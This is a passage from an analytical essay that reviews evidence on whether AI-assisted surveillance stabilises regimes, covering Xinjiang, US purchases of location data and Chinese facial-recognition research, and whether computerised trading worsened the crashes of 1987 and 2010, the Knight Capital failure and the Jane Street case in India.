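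In 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked official bulletin covering one week in June 2017. That week, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two thirds, to camps for "education and training" and put another 706 in criminal detention. The grounds for suspicion were so ordinary that most of these people were very unlikely to have been planning violence.

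The government said that the camps were schools, and that Xinjiang had no terrorist attacks in the years that followed. Even if there were no attacks, that doesn't show that the platform's predictions were accurate, because detaining a large part of a population would disrupt almost any group within it. The platform flagged people for questioning, but the government still needed officers to question them and guards for the camps. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that Xinjiang advertised about 90,000 police and security jobs in a single year as the system expanded.

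### Location data for sale

Many of the location records that American agencies can buy without a warrant come from advertising. When a phone app shows an advertisement, it often sends the phone's location and an identifying number to an exchange where advertisers bid for the space. Companies that receive this information can store and sell it. An officer with the right tool can then draw a shape on a map, list the phones that were inside it and see where each one spends the night. The data usually doesn't include the owner's name, but a home address makes the name easy to find.

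*CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* (Cox, 2026) revealed an internal document showing that Customs and Border Protection had used advertising data to track phones. Later that month, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told the Senate that the bureau also buys commercial data, which he said had produced "valuable intelligence" (The Washington Times, 2026). His predecessor had told Congress in 2023 that the FBI was not then buying location data from advertising.

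The ATF, which enforces federal gun laws, ran more than 300 warrantless searches with a phone-tracking tool called Webloc, according to ABC News' *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns* (2026). More than 200 of the searches were for active cases. The agency dropped the tool in June after two members of Congress objected. A prosecutor and a judge had earlier raised concerns about its use in an arson case, and the ATF had to get a court order for phone company data instead. Webloc's other customers include El Salvador's national police and Hungarian intelligence agencies.

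Medical bills, insurance claims and flight records are on sale as well as location data, according to the Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data*. According to *ODNI Report on Commercially Available Information*, advisers to the Director of National Intelligence warned that purchased data could identify everyone who attended a protest.

Senator Tom Cotton has defended the purchases on the grounds that the data is already on the market. It does seem odd to forbid the police to buy what any advertiser can buy, but the police, unlike advertisers, can arrest people. People who let a weather app see their location also have not knowingly agreed to help the police.

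Outsiders cannot judge how much the data purchases help, because agencies disclose so little. Senator Ron Wyden says the Defense Department did not let him reveal that the NSA buys Americans' data until he blocked the nomination of the agency's next director. The intelligence agencies published their first report on such purchases in September 2026. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) argues that Congress should require federal police agencies to do the same.

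### Do cameras prevent protests?

The best evidence that surveillance reduces unrest comes from China. Beraja and colleagues collected records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database built from news reports. They then searched nearly three million government contracts for those in which police and other security agencies bought facial-recognition AI, and compared the two sets of records. One police department in the north-east had ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

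When unrest in a prefecture (an area between a province and a county in size) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, purchases of this AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest rose, so the police were mostly reacting to it.

It was harder to find out whether the software worked. The police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so comparing places with more and less AI could make it look useless even if it prevented many protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police don't control. They had a program search 18 measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, for the combinations that best predicted unrest, especially on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Then they checked whether weather that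 favoured protests led to less unrest in places where the police already had more AI.

An extra standard deviation of AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and one of AI and cameras combined reduced it by about half. Cameras without AI made no clear difference.

The researchers found that AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect on unrest. This suggests that the result is not explained by well-run cities both buying more AI and having fewer protests. A prefecture's history of unrest did not explain it either.

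Still, the evidence is weaker than the headline results suggest. In the simplest version of the analysis, the main result is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, though it is once the researchers account for population. Their estimates also depend partly on random starting points. When they used the weather to estimate how much AI the police buy after unrest, their headline figure was about 0.38, but the median across 100 starting points was 0.24.

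Counting protests from news reports could also exaggerate the software's effect, if police with better software are also better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that the pattern was similar for more and less sensitive events.

The police contracts also helped the companies that won them. In the two years after its first contract from a security agency in an area with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products (an increase of 49%), some of them for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting, and its competitors did not measurably suffer. In this industry, spending on repression seems to have increased innovation, contrary to the common claim that dictatorships stifle innovation and so weaken themselves in the long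 run.

### Arrests instead of schools

Surveillance may also affect people who never protest. A ruler who can't tell opponents from supporters has a reason to keep everybody fairly content, for example by spending money on schools and clinics. If surveillance identifies the opponents, arresting them may cost less than keeping everybody content.

Xu Xu, a political scientist, tested this idea in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021). Chinese counties acquired digital surveillance systems at different times, so he compared how counties changed after getting one with how other counties changed over the same period. Counties that got a system spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods.

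This method accounts for lasting differences between counties, such as wealth, but not for every difference. For example, if officials installed the systems where they already expected more trouble, arrests might have risen anyway. The fall in public goods is harder to explain this way, because we would expect a worried government without good information to spend more on keeping people happy. If Xu is right, surveillance produces calm but may leave people with more to complain about.

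### The calibration dilemma

Any system that scores people by risk needs a threshold for acting on the score. Lowering the threshold flags more real opponents but also more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this trade-off "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that no amount of data or engineering will remove it.

The earlier example of 1,000 plotters among 100 million people shows how steep the trade-off can be. The error rates are invented.

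| Threshold | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Low (flags 99.9% of plotters and 1% of others) | 1 | about 1,000,000 |
| Medium (99% and 0.1%) | 10 | about 100,000 |
| High (80% and 0.01%) | 200 | about 10,000 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian think that in China the threshold rises and falls. The central government judges local officials partly by whether they prevent unrest, so they target many people. If this causes a backlash, the central government loosens the controls until the next sensitive moment.

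Their main example is the end of China's zero-Covid policy. Phone apps gave people a coloured health code, and a red code could keep them at home. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes to more than 1,300 people with money in banks that had frozen their deposits, some of whom were on their way to protest. This caused national outrage, and the government punished the officials. In November a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Urumqi, and many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped them. Protests spread across the country. Some people held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to ban. On 7 December the national government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules.

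The protests probably hastened the end of the policy, but the economic damage from lockdowns and the spread of a virus too fast to contain also contributed. Health codes were meant to find infected people, not dissidents, so they are an imperfect example of software that predicts political threats. Although the government ended the policy, police traced some of the protesters afterwards, reportedly using phone data to see who had been nearby.

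The calibration dilemma is real, but it doesn't determine how much damage the errors do. Better data can reduce both kinds of error at once, even if it never eliminates them. Rulers can also make false positives less damaging by responding mildly. A warning phone call from the police frightens an innocent person much less than a prison sentence, and it may be enough to keep a real organiser at home. The Stasi faced the same dilemma when it used human informers.

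Repression may limit how much the data can improve, though. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes a paper that describes a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". When people fear punishment, they stop posting what they think, so software meant to detect dissent has less data to learn from. Harsher repression would make its predictions worse. The software might work best on people who don't yet realise they should be careful.

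Carrozza and colleagues point out that the China Dissent Monitor, a project that counts protests, has recorded a continuing rise in dissent. This is compatible with the finding that facial recognition reduces unrest, because there might have been even more protests without it, but it is evidence against the idea that surveillance has given the party full control. So is the fact that the protests of November 2022 began in Urumqi, the capital of heavily surveilled Xinjiang.

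### Keeping quiet

Surveillance can change what people do even if nobody is watching them. Anastasopoulos and Lian refer to a "panopticon bluff", in which rulers benefit because citizens believe the surveillance system is better than it is. The panopticon was an eighteenth-century prison design in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was looking.

The Snowden documents let researchers measure this in democracies, because millions of people learned about the NSA's programmes in the same week. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, looked at traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban". In *Chilling Effects* (2016) he reported that views fell by at least a fifth after June 2013 and did not recover quickly. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in 11 countries and found that people became less likely to use terms they thought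 might get them into trouble with the American government.

These are small changes in behaviour, and interest in terrorism may have been fading for other reasons. They also concern what people read, which matters less for political stability than what they say or whether they organise. But almost nobody in these countries had been punished for reading an encyclopedia, and people who have seen their neighbours arrested presumably censor themselves far more.

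Surveillance can also do damage that outlasts the government. In East Germany, some Stasi district offices recruited many more informers than others. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. After reunification, people in the more heavily monitored counties trusted each other and their political institutions less. They also earned less and were more likely to be unemployed.

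It is unclear whether cameras do the same harm. Much of the damage in East Germany may have come from learning that a friend or colleague had been an informer, and camera surveillance involves no such betrayal. Trust in institutions may be more vulnerable than trust between people. Carrozza and colleagues suggest that people who constantly encounter censorship and monitoring lose confidence in the government responsible, and they cite research linking low trust to protest. If so, surveillance could eventually produce some of the unrest it was meant to prevent, though nobody has yet shown this whole sequence occurring.

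### Hidden dissent and sudden revolt

Before 1989, many East Europeans hid their dissent, a practice the economist Timur Kuran calls "preference falsification". In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he explained how it can end in sudden revolt. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before he or she joins in.

A very small change in what people think can turn a lone protest into a mass one. Suppose that in a group of ten people, one will protest alone, two will each join once two people are protesting, six will join once there are three, four, five, six, seven and eight protesters respectively, and one will never protest. The first person protests, nobody follows, and the government looks safe. But if one of the people who needed two others becomes slightly angrier and needs only one, that person joins the lone protester. There are now enough protesters for the next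 person to join, and so on until nine of the ten are in the street.

Surveillance makes protest riskier, so it raises most people's thresholds and makes such a chain reaction less likely to start. But it doesn't make anyone like the government more, and it makes it harder for both the government and its opponents to tell how close the group is to a revolt.

A ruler would be safer if computers could reveal what people really think. Purchases, friendships and private messages may reveal some of this, and social media certainly shows the government what people are complaining about. Other citizens see the same complaints, at least until censors intervene, and Carrozza and colleagues note that people can infer from a deleted post that something important has happened. Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, said in a discussion with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships* that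 social media had helped both organisers and governments, depending on who used it better.

Even with good information, a ruler may fall if the security forces do not suppress protests. The Stasi knew a lot about the discontent in East Germany in 1989, but when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, the large security force there did not open fire. In Bangladesh the government had bought tools for intercepting calls and tracking phones, but it fell in August 2024 after the army refused to keep suppressing protests. Lian argued in the *Journal of Democracy* in October 2026 that AI surveillance still has this weakness, because the people who carry out a ruler's orders can shirk or defect. Automated police and soldiers would remove much of it.

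### Stability or delay?

*The Digital Dictators* (2020), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, found that of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and those that survived had used more digital repression on average. This fits the Chinese evidence, but a rich government with a capable police force is more likely both to survive and to buy good software, so the comparison can't show how much the software contributed.

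Surveillance probably helps established autocracies last longer, but it is much less certain that it also makes them more fragile underneath. Kuran's theory explains how this could happen, but a theory of why revolutions surprise everyone is hard to test in advance. A revolt that surveillance postpones for thirty years may never come, because the ruler may die or change policy, and opponents may emigrate or give up. For most people living under such a government, even a delay could last the rest of their lives. On the other hand, the longer people hide their views, the more likely the government is to make mistakes that nobody dares to point out.

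Democracies have less to gain from surveillance because people can already say what they think of the government and vote it out. There is less hidden dissent to discover, and protest is a normal part of politics. Surveillance can still make a democracy more stable by preventing terrorist attacks, and the NSA's collection of foreigners' messages seems to have prevented some. The case for collecting everybody's records is much weaker.

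The greater danger in a democracy is that the people in office use surveillance to stay there. In the 1960s the FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and tried to use the recordings to destroy him. This took agents a great deal of work. Ball imagines a future administration that links protesters' anonymous accounts to their purchases and addresses, infiltrates their group chats with AI personas, and has facial recognition ready before the march begins. He says the technology for all of this already exists. The scenario is hypothetical, and Ball observes that most of the world reacted little to Snowden's revelations and that life in London goes on much as before under its cameras. But agencies that already buy location data would need few new powers to begin this kind of surveillance.

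Countries between democracy and autocracy may be the most exposed to the effects of computerised surveillance. China spent decades building its network of officials and informants before it added AI, while a weaker government can now buy a ready-made package of cameras and software. Carrozza and colleagues think such packages may help aspiring autocrats more than established ones, and name Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia among the interested governments. Buyers without a human network like China's will get less out of the equipment. But partial democracies were already the least stable regimes in Goldstone and colleagues' data, and their leaders may need only a modest advantage over a divided opposition to end competitive elections.

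## Has computerised trading made market crashes worse?

A trading program can act by itself, whereas a police database that suggests whom to arrest still relies on officers to make the arrest. The program can sell shares in a fraction of a second, and the lower price may then lead other programs to sell. Many people have blamed trading programs for the American stock market crash of October 1987 and the much briefer one of May 2010.

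On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6%. In the crash of 1929, before the market had computers, the index took two days to fall by about 23%, losing 12.8% on the first day and 11.7% on the second.

### Insurance that worked by selling

President Reagan asked a task force under Nicholas Brady, an investment banker, to explain the crash. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) concluded that the crash began on 14 October with two fairly ordinary pieces of news. The American trade deficit was about $1.5 billion larger than investors had expected, which pushed up interest rates, and members of Congress proposed ending tax benefits for company takeovers. By Friday evening share prices were down about 10%.

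The fall set off automatic selling by pension funds and other institutions that used a trading strategy called "portfolio insurance". A computer model calculated how much of a fund should be in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market. The fund was supposed to sell shares as prices fell, so that it would hold mostly cash after a large fall. Under a typical model, a 10% fall meant selling more than 20% of the portfolio.

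Selling hundreds of different shares was slow and expensive, so most of these funds instead sold stock index futures, which are contracts whose value rises and falls with an index. When heavy selling made the futures cheaper than the shares in the index, traders called arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold the shares to profit from the difference. The New York Stock Exchange's electronic order system let them sell a basket of shares at once, and their trades spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York.

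Portfolio insurance could protect one fund, because the rest of the market could easily absorb its sales. But by October 1987 funds were using it for $60–90 billion of shares, more than four times the amount at the start of the year. According to their models, the funds should have sold at least $12 billion of shares by Friday evening, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One client learned over the weekend that it should sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could see these sales coming, so some sold first and planned to buy back at a lower price.

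### How a small fall becomes a large one

A simple model shows why the amount of insured money mattered so much. Suppose bad news lowers prices by *s*, and every fall triggers sales that lower prices further by a fraction *f* of that fall. The first round of sales lowers prices by *fs*, the second by *f*²*s*, and so on. If *f* is less than 1, the total fall is:

*s* + *fs* + *f*²*s* + … = *s* / (1 − *f*)

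A 3% shock becomes a 7.5% fall if *f* is 0.6, and a 30% fall if *f* is 0.9. If *f* is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and prices keep falling until new buyers arrive or the exchange closes.

The task force's figures give a rough idea of how *f* might have grown during 1987. This estimate assumes that funds sell 20% of their insured shares after a 10% fall, and that every $10 billion of sales lowers prices by 5%, which is an invented figure.

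| Insured shares | Sales after a 10% fall | *f* | Total fall after a 3% shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $3 billion | 0.15 | 3.5% |
| $60 billion | $12 billion | 0.6 | 7.5% |
| $90 billion | $18 billion | 0.9 | 30% |

Increasing insured shares from $15 billion to $60 billion roughly doubles the fall, but adding another $30 billion quadruples it. A strategy can therefore seem safe for years, then become dangerous quite suddenly as more funds adopt it.

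In a real market, *f* changes from hour to hour. Bargain hunters reduce it by buying when prices are low, while frightened investors increase it by selling by hand. Nobody can calculate its true value for 1987, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen on the news alone.

### Black Monday

Before the New York Stock Exchange opened on 19 October, its electronic system already held almost $500 million of orders to sell at any price. Each company's shares had a "specialist", a dealer responsible for keeping trade in them orderly, and many of these dealers faced so many sellers that they did not open trading for the first hour. Prices recovered a little around eleven, but from 11:40 selling by the portfolio insurers overwhelmed the buyers. One client sold 13 baskets of shares, each worth almost $100 million, before it stopped at about two o'clock.

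By then the electronic system was running so late that some arbitrageurs had stopped using it. They could no longer sell shares reliably, so they also stopped buying futures. Futures prices fell far below share prices, which made shares look expensive and put off potential buyers. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter, more than it had lost between 11:40 and 2:00.

The link between Chicago and New York carried selling from one market to the other, but when it failed, the futures market lost some of its most important buyers and both markets fell faster. This complicates the idea that tight coupling made the crash worse.

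The portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures that day, over 40% of the trading by everyone except the futures market's own dealers. Three of them also sold just under $2 billion of shares, about a tenth of all the shares sold. These are large amounts for so few institutions, but others sold most of the shares. One group of mutual funds sold about $800 million of shares because its customers were asking for their money back, as customers could also have done in 1929.

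GAO's *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988) blamed a combination of economic, political, psychological and trading factors. Share prices had been very high by historical standards that summer. London and Tokyo also fell steeply, although portfolio insurance was much less common there. But those markets often followed New York, so their falls don't show that New York would have fallen without it. Prices would probably have fallen a good deal even without computers. The automatic selling very likely made the fall faster and deeper, but it is hard to say how much deeper.

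### Funds that owned the same shares

Portfolio insurers were dangerous as a group because they all had to sell at the same time. Something similar happened to a group of hedge funds in the week of 6 August 2007. These "quantitative" funds used statistics to choose shares. They bought those that seemed cheap, and borrowed and sold those that seemed expensive, hoping to profit whether the market rose or fell. Many of them suddenly lost more than they ever had before.

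Khandani and Lo (2007) suggested in an early draft of *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* that one large fund or bank trading desk had been forced to sell quickly, perhaps because its lenders had demanded more collateral. It would have sold the shares it owned and bought back the ones it had borrowed and sold. The first group fell in price and the second rose, which hurt every fund with the same positions. Some of those funds then had to reduce their own positions, which hurt the others again.

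Finance researchers call this crowding. Crowding can be severe even when the market as a whole hardly moves, because the funds are buying about as much as they are selling. It also makes *f* depend on how much the funds have borrowed. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its investors' money and borrows to build positions worth $800 million. If those positions lose 3%, the fund loses $24 million, almost a quarter of its investors' money, and its lenders may insist that it sell. A fund with the same $100 million and no loans would have lost $3 million and could have waited.

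Khandani and Lo could not see what the funds owned, so they built imaginary portfolios using five common ways of valuing shares and calculated how much those portfolios would have gained or lost. The published version of their study, Khandani and Lo (2011), used records of individual trades to find two bursts of selling. The first lasted 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August, and a larger one ran from the market's opening on 6 August until 1 p.m. From 8 August, some of the firms that normally stood ready to buy also withdrew. This explanation fits the data well but is still a reconstruction.

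Funds that give their computers the same data may all agree and still be wrong, like Agre's courts that all search the same databases. When the funds are wrong, they have few buyers to sell to.

### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour, in what became known as the Flash Crash. The two main market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated it and wrote a joint report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote at length in *The Flash Crash*.

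Investors were already nervous that day about government debt in Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures on an index of 500 large American companies. Each minute the program tried to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the order would be finished.

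Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs profit from reacting within thousandths or millionths of a second. They hold contracts only briefly, so they soon wanted to sell. Arbitrageurs also bought futures while selling shares, which spread the selling to the stock market, as in 1987.

Shortly before 2:45 the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought, and prices fell further. Few other buyers were left, so the traders began to pass contracts among themselves. According to the regulators, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

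CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the mutual fund's program responded to the higher trading volume by selling more. This was a mistake because volume can rise without any new buyers. If people trade 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program will try to sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the total reaches 60,000, the program will try to sell 5,400.

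By 2:45:28 the remaining orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and the mutual fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts as it fell. The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers came back, and over the next 23 minutes the price rose 6.4%, back to roughly where it had begun.

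Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Many of the sellers were ordinary people who had left instructions to sell automatically if a price dropped. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. At its lowest point the Dow was down almost 1,000 points, and American shares had briefly lost about $1 trillion in value.

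### Did the fast traders cause it?

Kirilenko and colleagues had records identifying the account behind every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They classified 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, because they traded far more often than the others and never held a large position for long. Those 16 accounts made up about 29% of the trading volume on the day of the crash.

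Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, while the mutual fund wanted to sell 75,000. The researchers concluded that the fast traders did not start the crash but did make it worse. When only a few contracts were left to buy or sell at the current price, the fast traders were much more likely than slower dealers to take them just before the price moved. This speeds up tiny price changes by a few thousandths of a second on a calm day, but it can add to the fall during heavy selling.

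The later version of *The Flash Crash*, published in the *Journal of Finance*, makes the narrower claim that the fast traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change as prices fell. This is some evidence against the charge that they panicked. But it also suggests that a program can trade exactly as it does on a calm day and still contribute to a crash, so testing it in normal conditions would not have revealed the danger.

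The regulators' report relied partly on an early version of this research, so the two accounts are not independent. The CFTC later stopped outside academics from using the data, and the researchers doubted that anyone else could ever check their results. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the mutual fund's program only offered contracts and waited for buyers to accept, which would make it a less likely cause. But other researchers found that about half of the program's orders were to sell at once at whatever price was available.

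The CFTC (2015) charged another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the price of E-mini contracts. He had placed orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called "spoofing", to make other traders think that many people wanted to sell. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on several days, including 6 May, and that the court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention rather than jail, partly because he had helped the government to catch other cheats.

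Sarao's fake orders may have slightly weakened an already fragile market. But he did the same thing on other days without causing a crash, so the fake orders can't fully explain this one. The mutual fund's order was unusually large, and it came when buyers were already scarce.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A broken program can also do great damage without setting off a crash. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, installed new code in the system that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012, a fault stopped the system from recognising when it had completed an order, so it kept sending more. The system sent over four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, according to the regulator's count in CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*.

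Knight Capital traded 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC found that one of Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and nobody acted on them. The SEC fined the firm $12 million for lacking safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). NORAD had a similar weakness in 1980, when it failed to check the messages its computers sent.

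The mistake nearly bankrupted Knight, but most of the damage was confined to the firm. No other firm was running the faulty code, and Knight's losses were largely gains for the traders who sold it overpriced shares. Investors rescued Knight within days, and a competitor took it over the following year. The outcome could have been much worse if Knight had owed billions of dollars to banks that were themselves short of money, or if ten firms had installed the same software.

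### Cheaper trading on ordinary days

People study these four episodes because something went wrong, so they are a poor sample of what computers do in financial markets. On a normal day, automation makes trading cheaper. The economists Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld found that automated trading helped prices reflect new information sooner and narrowed the spread, which is the gap between the price at which an investor can buy a share and the lower price at which they could immediately sell it. If the spread narrows from 12 cents to 2 cents, someone who buys 1,000 shares and later sells them saves $100.

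In the E-mini market of 2010, the smallest possible spread between buying and selling prices was $12.50 on a contract worth about $50,000, or 0.025%. Kirilenko and colleagues attribute much of the saving from such narrow spreads to technology, since a firm can reuse a trading program written for one market in many others at little extra cost. They also think that brief crashes shake some investors' confidence but probably do little to stop markets from directing money where it is useful.

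Human dealers may not handle a crash better than computers. In 1987 the selling overwhelmed the specialists in New York, who were people with a duty to keep trading orderly. They had at most about $3 billion to buy shares with on a day when investors sold $21 billion.

But the specialists ended that Monday holding more than $1 billion of shares that few others had wanted. In 2010 the high-frequency traders and slower dealers in the E-mini market never held more than about 6,000 contracts between them, worth roughly $300 million, and they had no duty to buy. The comparison is rough, because the specialists covered a whole exchange and the E-mini is a single product. Still, it suggests that automation has made small trades cheaper without ensuring anybody will buy when a very large seller arrives.

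The task force described an "illusion of liquidity" in 1987. Liquidity is the ability to sell quickly without lowering the price much. Each portfolio insurer could sell easily on an ordinary day and assumed that this would still be true when they all needed to sell. Narrow spreads can encourage the same mistake, because they reflect the cost of a small sale and are almost no guide to the cost of a large one.

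### Why some crashes stay on the exchange

Most people who were not trading on 6 May 2010 lost nothing. The crash of 1987 came closer to affecting everyone. Its most dangerous moment came around noon on the Tuesday, the day after prices fell furthest. Futures fell by 27% between 10:00 and 12:15, and rumours spread that the Chicago clearinghouse, which guarantees payments between futures traders, could not pay. The rumours were false, but two New York investment banks had to wait until late afternoon for about $1.5 billion.

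While firms waited for money, they needed loans to meet their own payments, and they feared the banks would refuse. The task force thought a widespread breakdown of credit had seemed quite possible for a time. Officials at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, helped prevent this by announcing before trading began that it would provide the financial system with the money it needed. That afternoon large companies also announced they would buy back their own shares, and the Dow ended the day more than 100 points higher. The American economy kept growing in 1988.

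Debt is the most plausible reason some crashes hurt people who own no shares. Someone who had paid $100 in cash for shares would have had $77.40 left after Black Monday's fall, and the loss would have harmed nobody else. Someone who had put in $20 and borrowed $80 would have lost the whole $20 and still owed $2.60 more than the shares were worth. The lender would then have lost money too. If the lender is a bank that has borrowed most of its money, it may have to stop lending to sound businesses, which may then lay off workers.

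Speed seems to matter much less. The crisis of 2008 grew out of lending against houses, which take weeks or months to sell. Banks failed and millions of people lost their jobs, and none of this required high-speed trading. In 2010 the E-mini market fell and recovered so quickly that most lenders had no time to demand their money back, so a fast crash that reverses may even be safer for borrowers than a slow one that lasts.

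The comparison can't prove that debt makes the difference, because these crises also differed in how long prices stayed low and how quickly central banks acted. There was plenty of debt in 1987, and nobody knows what would have happened if the Federal Reserve had done nothing.

Computers can also affect how much risk people take before a crash. Pension fund managers who used portfolio insurance typically bought more shares as the market rose in 1987, because they believed the model would let them sell in time. Their purchases helped push prices up before the crash. A bank that trusts a model in the same way may lend more than it otherwise would, which could do far more harm than any program that sells too fast.

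## Who profits from faster trading, and what would AI agents change?

Speed earns trading firms money on ordinary days, when markets aren't crashing. In 2010 an American company, Spread Networks, opened a roughly $300 million cable between Chicago and New York. It cut a message's round-trip time from about 16 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

Firms pay for such links because related prices in the two cities don't always move at the same moment. E-mini futures and a fund called SPY follow the same index, so their prices move together over a minute, but not over a millisecond. If the futures rise first, a program can sell them and buy the fund before its price catches up. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) measured these price gaps with exchange data recorded to the millisecond. The median gap lasted 97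 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, according to the Richmond Fed.

Each gap remained as profitable as before, despite faster competition. New gaps open whenever the index moves, and somebody is always first to exploit them. Faster machines therefore affected who earned the profits and how much firms had to spend to compete for them, but not how large the profits were.

### Races on the London exchange

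Other investors pay for part of this prize. Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share for £10.00, and news then makes it worth £10.01. The dealer tries to cancel the offer while fast traders try to accept it. If a fast trader's order arrives before the cancellation, the dealer loses a penny. Dealers who expect to lose some of these races charge all their customers slightly more to cover the losses.

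The races are hard to study because ordinary market data show only the winner. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) also identified the losers, using messages to the London Stock Exchange that included failed orders and cancellations. The 2.2 billion messages covered shares in 350 large British companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

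Aquilina and colleagues found that trading firms raced each other about once a minute in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of all the wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half the smallest step by which a price can move, but together the races amounted to a tax of roughly 0.005% on trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. The researchers estimated that exchanges designed to prevent these races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year was at stake in share markets worldwide.

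The worldwide figure of $5 billion is rough because it is extrapolated from 43 days of trading on one exchange. Automation has also made ordinary trades much cheaper, so the figure doesn't mean investors would be $5 billion better off without computers. The waste comes from competing over the last few millionths of a second, which helps one firm beat another but does little for people saving for retirement. That is a good reason to redesign exchanges, but there is no evidence that a cost this small makes a financial crisis more likely.

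### Jane Street in India

Large trading firms have other advantages besides speed. They have a lot of capital, and their software can value thousands of linked contracts at once. In July 2025 the Indian market regulator, SEBI, accused the American firm Jane Street of using such advantages to manipulate an index of Indian bank shares.

The case concerned options, contracts whose payout depends on the level of the index on a particular day. SEBI alleged that on the mornings of those days Jane Street bought large amounts of bank shares and futures, which pushed the index up, while using options to place a much larger bet that it would fall. Later in the day it sold the shares and futures, which pushed the index down. On 17 January 2024, by SEBI's account, the firm lost about $7 million on shares and futures but made about $88 million on options. Options trading that day was hundreds of times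 larger than trading in the shares, so a firm that could move share prices could profit from much larger bets on options.

India's securities regulator, SEBI, temporarily banned Jane Street from the market and ordered the seizure of about $570 million in alleged illegal gains. Jane Street denied manipulation and described its trades as "basic index arbitrage trading". By the firm's account, the options implied a higher price for the index than the shares did, so it bought the cheaper shares and sold the index through options, which brings the two prices back into line.

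Both accounts can explain why the firm bought shares while betting against them. The strongest part of SEBI's case is its claim that the options bet was several times larger than the share purchases, since an arbitrageur normally keeps the two sides roughly equal. But the order was interim, so it was an accusation and not a final finding. Jane Street deposited the money, and SEBI lifted the ban within weeks. In September 2025 the firm appealed to a tribunal, arguing that SEBI had withheld documents it needed for its defence. The tribunal had not decided the appeal by the end of that year.

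Whatever the outcome, it is fairly clear that firms using algorithms profit in this market. In 2024 SEBI reported that foreign funds and professional trading firms made nearly all their profits through algorithms, while 93% of individuals who traded such contracts had lost money over three years. This doesn't show that anyone cheated, because individuals who bet on short-term price movements usually lose money after fees.

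### Does trading profit buy political power?

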